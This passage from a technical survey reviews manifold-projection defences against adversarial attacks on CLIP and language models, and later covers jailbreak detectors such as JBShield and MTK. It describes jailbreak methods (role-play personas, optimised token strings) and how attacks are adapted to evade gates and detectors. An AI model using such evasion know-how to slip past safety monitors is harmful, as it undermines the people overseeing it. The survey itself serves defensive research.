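Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images drift slightly less than those of clean ones, so TTC flags images with a small drift. Because the difference is slight, it also flags many clean images. Malik and colleagues found that the order reverses under stronger noise. They attribute this to the attack moving the embedding into a small region off the clean manifold. Weak noise leaves the embedding inside that region, but strong noise pushes it out and far from where it started. A clean embedding moves around within a broad region of similar images.

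Their gate therefore adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and activates the defence only if the drift exceeds 0.85. This check takes one extra forward pass. The table gives averages over eight datasets, with 100-step PGD attacks at ε = 4/255. AOM, another existing defence, moves the embedding directly. It averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies, then moves the original embedding to that average and 40% further.

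| Defence | Applied to | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| TTC | Every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| TTC | Images with low drift, weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC | Images with high drift, strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM | Every image | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| AOM | Images with high drift, strong noise | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| R-TPT | Every image | 75.7% | 61.9% |
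| R-TPT with TTC | TTC only on images with high drift | 74.1% | 72.2% |

The new gate raised TTC's clean accuracy by 11.5 points and lowered its accuracy under attack by 0.1 points. It left 90.34% of clean images unchanged and flagged the other 9.66%. If the flagged images were typical, TTC would have lowered accuracy on them by 54.8 points and overall clean accuracy by 5.3 points. The actual overall loss was 2.9 points, perhaps because CLIP already misclassified many of the flagged images.

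Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight datasets, which could inflate the result. But the gate also helped on ImageNet and four of its variants, where it raised the average of clean and attacked accuracy for TTC from 56.1% to 66.2%.

Backdoor as Probe sets the threshold for correction at 1.93, the 95th percentile of the responses to clean ImageNet images, so about one clean image in twenty triggers a correction. Raising the threshold improved clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

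A gate also lets an attack succeed by evading detection, because attacked images that pass the gate go to undefended CLIP, which classifies almost none of them correctly. If a share m of attacked images evades detection and the defence correctly classifies a share D of the rest, robust accuracy is about (1 − m)·D. With D at 70%, an attacker who gets half of the images past the gate reduces robust accuracy from 70% to 35%.

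### An attacker who knows CLIP but not the defence

No attack in the drift-gating experiments is designed to evade the gate. Malik and colleagues compute every attack on undefended CLIP, and say that TTC, AOM and R-TPT were originally tested the same way. All the attacked accuracies in the table above are therefore for transfer attacks, in the terms used for other defences.

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) justifies the assumption that an attacker knows CLIP but not the defence by noting that CLIP's weights are public, whereas companies usually keep their test-time defences private. This is true of many attackers today. But robustness then depends on secrecy, as with Li and colleagues' hidden autoencoder, and publishing the defence largely removes that secrecy. Even an attacker who only suspects a drift gate could add a penalty on drift to the attack, as Wang and colleagues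 did with the probe's response.

The assumption has a large effect on TTC's robustness. *ATAC* (2025) tested TTC at ε = 4/255 against two attacks designed to defeat it, one of which looks for images whose embedding hardly moves when TTC tries to push it away. TTC lost most of its robustness. ATAC's own defence also lost most of its robustness to attacks designed to defeat it, but kept more than TTC did.

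Even when the attacker doesn't know about the defence, TTC's results vary widely between tests. *TTP* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 6.8% for TTC under 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255, while Malik and colleagues measured 69.7% at the same attack size. The two tests used different versions of CLIP and different collections of datasets, so the higher figure may be a poor guide to TTC's accuracy on another model.

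*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) shows that accuracy under attacks on CLIP without the defence can be a poor measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, its defence scored 74.30% at ε = 1/255, 83.00% at 4/255, 83.67% at 8/255 and 84.51% at 16/255, which is slightly above its clean accuracy of 84.49%. Accuracy can rise with ε because the attack doesn't target the defence. A larger change may push the embedding further into the region that the defence detects, making the change easier to undo.

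In adversarially trained versions of CLIP, clean and attacked images drift by nearly the same amount, so the gate is no use. DeltaCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained at large scale, averaged 49.86% accuracy under attack on the eight datasets with no defence added. The best gated results are more than 20 points higher, but DeltaCLIP-L faced a stricter test because its attacker knew the whole system, which has no hidden component.

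## Learned manifolds of language-model activations

Attacks on language models include word swaps such as TextFooler's and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. These attacks have no direct equivalent of epsilon. For word swaps, researchers usually limit the share of words changed and require the new text to stay close in meaning, but a jailbreak can be almost any text.

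Language models also avoid the problems of a shared batch. They keep one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer and normalise each vector by its own statistics, so a defence that corrects these vectors can work on a single prompt.

### Projecting the embedding of a text

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) applies the idea behind Defense-GAN to text. The defence places a generator, trained on the embeddings of clean texts, between a model such as BERT and its final classifier. One of the generator's outputs then replaces the input text's embedding.

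Their generator G takes a random vector z and a discrete code c, so its outputs can form separate pieces, one per code. During training, a second network Q tries to recover the code from the generated embedding, and a term in the loss rewards G for making this possible. Training also learns how often each code should occur, so superfluous codes drop out. At inference:

1. Q estimates which piece t belongs to.
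2. The defender draws k random vectors z and computes G(z, c) for each.
3. The classifier receives whichever of these outputs is closest to t.

The table gives accuracy without the projection, then with it. Yelp is a dataset of business reviews, and RoBERTa and XLNet are models related to BERT. PWWS replaces words with synonyms, as TextFooler does, while BERT-Attack uses BERT to generate replacements. The attacks could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on the other datasets.

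| Model and dataset | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.4% → 94.3% | 39.2% → 70.0% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% → 92.2% | 6.5% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.2% → 93.3% | 4.4% → 60.5% | 1.0% → 66.8% | 0.1% → 51.6% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 96.6% → 96.6% | 37.0% → 68.9% | 20.1% → 70.9% | 9.0% → 51.0% |
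| XLNet, IMDB | 93.6% → 93.6% | 7.1% → 25.3% | 2.3% → 37.9% | 1.4% → 21.3% |

The projection beat three other defences in most settings. An exception was XLNet on IMDB, where a form of adversarial training scored 42.9% under the PWWS attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed for these models, though a larger BERT lost 1.8 points on AG News. Classifying 1,000 film reviews took 56 seconds with the projection and 27 without it.

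Nguyen and Luu also tested whether attacks move embeddings off the manifold. On IMDB, the embeddings of attacked reviews were further from the generator's outputs than those of clean reviews. Replacing the same share of words with random synonyms barely changed the distances, so the increase came from the attacker's particular choice of words.

Accuracy under attack depended heavily on modelling the manifold as separate pieces. With a generator that used only a Gaussian z, accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3% for BERT and from 51.6% to 2.9% for RoBERTa. Jang and colleagues had predicted problems with connected generators, but the size of the drop is surprising. The average distance between an embedding and its projection rose only from 3.1 to 3.7 for BERT and from 17.7 to 19.6 for RoBERTa.

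A closer projection did not help either. Drawing more vectors z slightly reduced robustness, and refining each draw by gradient descent gave 26.5% to 33.1% under BERT-Attack, compared with 33.7% for plain sampling. Nguyen and Luu suggest that a longer search reaches regions of z that were rare in the generator's training. A less favourable explanation is that a coarse, random projection obscures the changes in the model's scores that all three attacks use to choose which words to swap. Defense-GAN's inexact search had disrupted attacks in a similar way until Athalye and colleagues attacked it differently. None of the three text attacks exploits knowledge of the projection, so the results don't settle which explanation is right.

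### Self-healing language models

In *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead correct the activations at every layer. They build on the closed-loop controller for image classifiers but avoid its slow solver by assuming that every layer only rotates or reflects its input. Under this assumption, the best corrections have a closed form, so the method reduces to a partial projection at each layer, with strengths that the defender computes once in advance.

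The name comes from the PID controllers used in industrial engineering, which respond to the present error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). In this defence, the proportional part pulls each activation toward a linear subspace learned from clean text. The integral part does the same to the sum of the activations so far, and the derivative part does it to the difference between the activations of consecutive layers. In tests, the integral part made results worse, perhaps because it adds up noise from many layers, so Chen and colleagues dropped it. The derivative part raised accuracy under attack by 2.35 points on average.

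The largest model was OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy without the correction is listed first.

| Dataset | Clean | A2T | PSO | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.2% → 88.7% | 49.2% → 63.3% | 48.0% → 60.1% | 17.6% → 41.8% | 16.6% → 44.7% |
| MNLI | 86.9% → 84.3% | 54.5% → 65.9% | 45.1% → 59.1% | 24.1% → 46.0% | 21.7% → 49.1% |

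OPT-1.3B processed 10,000 texts in 123.5 seconds without the correction, 124.1 seconds with it, and 757 seconds with the older iterative solver. On four smaller models, the average gain was nearly 10 points after ordinary training and about 5 after adversarial training.

The usual trade-off in choosing a subspace also appears here. The results below are for another of the models, RoBERTa-large, with subspaces that kept 85% to 99% of the variance of clean activations.

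| Variance kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 92.4% | 26.4% |
| 99% | 92.0% | 36.9% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| 85% | 44.5% | 40.5% |

At the lower variance settings, the iterative solver preserved clean accuracy much better than the closed form did, with 90.5% accuracy at 90% of the variance. The closed form depends on assumptions that don't hold in real models. For example, it requires the subspace for activations to be orthogonal to the subspace for differences between layers. At the sixth layer of OPT-1.3B, these subspaces have 549 and 1,535 dimensions, a total of 2,084 in a space of 2,048, so they must overlap and can't be orthogonal.

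Chen and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-large on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. The average gain was only 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.1). These questions are ordinary sentences, so their activations may contain little that a projection could remove.

The main text does not specify whether the word swaps were chosen by attacking the corrected model or the original. If it was the original, the gains show only robustness to transferred attacks, and Croce and colleagues had already shown that such gains can shrink quickly. An adaptive test would be straightforward because the correction at each layer is a fixed linear map with an exact gradient.

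### The Generative Latent Prior

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model, the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), on language-model activations, which linear subspaces describe only crudely. GLP models the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model adds to and passes on. They collected these vectors from the middle layer of two Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, as the models processed a billion tokens of web text. GLP treats each token's vector as a separate example.

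Training mixes each clean activation z₀ with Gaussian noise e:

z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·e, with t between 0 and 1.

GLP receives z_t and t and learns to predict e − z₀, the direction from the clean activation to the noise. To generate an activation, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t = 0.

To move an existing activation toward the manifold, Luo and colleagues first rescale it to the training data's mean and variance. They then mix it with noise in equal parts (t = ½) and denoise it over 20 time points. Diffusion purification does the same to images and involves the same trade-off in choosing the amount of noise.

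The effect is easy to calculate if the activations are Gaussian and the denoiser is ideal. Let h be one principal component of the rescaled activation, with variance v on clean data. Starting from t = ½, many small steps turn it into

√(v/(v + 1)) · (h + noise), where the noise has variance 1.

As with the simpler Gaussian denoiser, displacements persist in high-variance components and shrink in low-variance ones. They are multiplied by 0.995 at variance v = 100 and by about 0.1 at v = 0.01. At v = 1, the output keeps 71% of the original value but contains equally strong noise, so clean information is degraded too. GLP can represent curved and separate regions that this formula does not capture, but like any projection it preserves changes that look like natural variation.

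GLP's samples resemble real activations more closely than the output of a sparse autoencoder does. A sparse autoencoder is a common tool that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned directions. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for the largest GLP's samples and 1.99 for the autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. Denoising the larger Llama's activations with GLP raised the next-token prediction loss on clean text by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder.

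Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on the smaller Llama and fitted the training loss L to the number of arithmetic operations C:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1·C^(−0.169).

Each 60-fold increase in computation therefore halves the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.52.

The main application of GLPs is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for instance to make its writing more positive. A large vector has a stronger effect but can turn the output into repetitive nonsense. Denoising the steered activations with a GLP gave a stronger effect at the same fluency, as judged by another language model. This held for positive sentiment, for directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, and for three personality traits. For sentiment, GLPs trained with more compute did better.

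Luo and colleagues did not test GLP as a defence against adversarial inputs, and their steering results give mixed evidence about whether it would work. GLP repaired the damage from a large displacement but kept the displacement's intended meaning, which for one of the three traits was "evil". A defence would need to remove that intended meaning when a prompt has pushed the activations toward compliance with a harmful request. GLP also processes each token separately, so it would miss an attack in which every token's activation is plausible and only the combination is unusual.

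The GLP for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, and running it about 20 times per token would take roughly eight times as much arithmetic as Llama itself needs. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work could use GLP's loss on an activation as a sign that something is unusual, which would take less computation.

### Activations that no prompt produces

Luo and colleagues describe the denoised activations as lying on the manifold. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use a much stricter standard, which an activation meets only if some prompt produces it exactly. They prove that steered activations almost surely do not meet this standard.

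A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Let r′ be the natural activation at some position of one prompt, and r the activation at some position of another prompt steered with a randomly drawn vector v. By the theorem, the probability that r = r′ is zero.

The proof treats the squared distance ‖r − r′‖² as a function of the model's weights and v. If the model's activation functions are analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so is this distance. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, so a single choice of weights and v with a nonzero distance proves that the distance is nonzero for almost all choices. Earlier work on unsteered models supplies one at v = 0. Mishra and colleagues extend the result to the steering vectors that researchers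 use in practice, which are differences between average activations on two sets of prompts. They also show that if someone picks v to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

The theorem assumes that training started from random weights and took finitely many steps. It also applies to exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. More importantly, it doesn't establish how far steered activations are from those a prompt can produce. By analogy, a random shift almost surely turns a number with at most six decimals into one with more, but the result is always within half a millionth of a number with at most six. Mishra and colleagues address distance separately in experiments on three models. Two search methods, neither of which could try every prompt, found none whose activations came close to the steered ones.

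Under the strict definition, GLP's output is almost certainly off the manifold too, because a sample from a continuous distribution will almost never land exactly on an isolated point. The definition is also useless for a defender. Every jailbreak is a prompt, so its activations are already on the strict manifold, and a perfect projection would leave them unchanged. A defence needs a statistical definition of "on the manifold", such as "probable for the activations of ordinary text". Projection can then restrict an attacker who controls just the prompt, but only to the extent that harmful prompts have improbable activations.

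Mishra and colleagues argue that, in safety testing, switching off a model's refusals by steering does not show that any prompt could do the same. Likewise, a defence's success at cleaning up steered activations is weak evidence that it would stop jailbreaks, which work through the prompt.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

The central difficulty for projection is that many jailbreaks are fluent. A request wrapped in a story or a role-play may be as ordinary, word by word, as a harmless message. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a filter that rejects improbable text. Across five models, the filter flagged between 33% and 85% of prompts from an attack that appends an optimised string of odd tokens, but at most 1% of prompts in which another language model had rewritten the request in natural language. These results show that a fluent attack can stay close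 to normal writing. However, the filter measures the probability of the text, not of its activations, which could still be unusual.

Projection could even make a language model more likely to comply with harmful requests. An image classifier benefits when projection moves the activations of an adversarially perturbed horse image back towards those of clean horse images. But a language model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, and projecting its activations onto a manifold learned only from harmless prompts might remove the component that signals harm. Defences against jailbreaks have mostly used activations in other ways.

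In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) defend against jailbreaks by skipping some of the model's layers. They compress each layer's activations to 20 learned factors and train a simple classifier per layer to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. At inference, the activation passes unchanged around every layer where the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeds 0.7. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its trained refusals, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected. Bypassing only the attention components stopped 61 of the jailbreaks.

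Kadali and Papalexakis counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a stopped jailbreak, so the 78 stopped jailbreaks were not all refusals. They also do not report how many of the prompts the same model failed to answer without bypassing, and there may have been some. The training and test jailbreaks came from related collections of prompts that people had shared online, and the study did not test optimised attacks or an attacker who knew about the bypass. Most of the 22 successful jailbreaks assigned the model a persona and kept reinforcing it throughout the prompt.

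JBShield moves activations along two chosen directions. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues define a "toxic" concept as the main direction of the differences between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. They derive a "jailbreak" concept in the same way from the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. They found that jailbreaks usually still activate the toxic concept, but that the jailbreak concept overrides it. If a prompt activates both concepts strongly enough, JBShield adds the toxic direction to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction, which makes a refusal more likely.

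With 30 example jailbreaks for each type of attack, JBShield detected nine types on five models with an average accuracy of 95%. The correction reduced the attacks' average success rate from 61% to about 2%, though it was still 10% on Mistral-7B. Performance on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than two percentage points.

The detector is less reliable when a harmless request looks like a jailbreak. On 850 jailbreak templates filled with harmless content, it classified 97% correctly on Llama2-7B but wrongly flagged about four fifths on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also tested the defence against three attacks adapted to it. The attacks' success rates averaged 3.6%, 4.0% and 0.4% over the five models, with a maximum of 18%. (The paper's text gives 0.4% for the first attack, but the figures in its table average 3.6%.) Most of the defences in this field have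 faced less demanding tests, although this one used only 50 prompts per model and attack.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, which detects jailbreaks without changing the activations. MTK stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts at every layer. For a new prompt, it sorts the stored prompts by distance at each layer and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer, so its ranks stay low. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts flags any other pattern, and the defender needs no example jailbreaks.

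On Llama2-7B, MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It also flagged 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. A quarter of the stored harmless prompts were of this kind, which probably helped keep that rate low. Against attacks adapted to each detector, four earlier methods detected between 0% and 28% of jailbreaks, while MTK detected 76% on Llama2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B. About 17% of attempts on Llama2-7B and 13% on Vicuna-7B both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. Ranks have no useful derivative, so the attacker had to optimise a smooth substitute. A better substitute, or a search without gradients, might lower the detection rate.

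In the paths that MTK records, jailbreaks tended to lie near harmful requests in the middle layers and drifted toward harmless ones in the later layers, sometimes crossing back and forth on the way. By the time the model is about to comply, the activation may already lie among those of ordinary prompts, and projecting it onto the harmless manifold would change little. Projecting at the middle layers would change the activation more, but it would move it toward the harmless requests, which is the direction the attacker wants.
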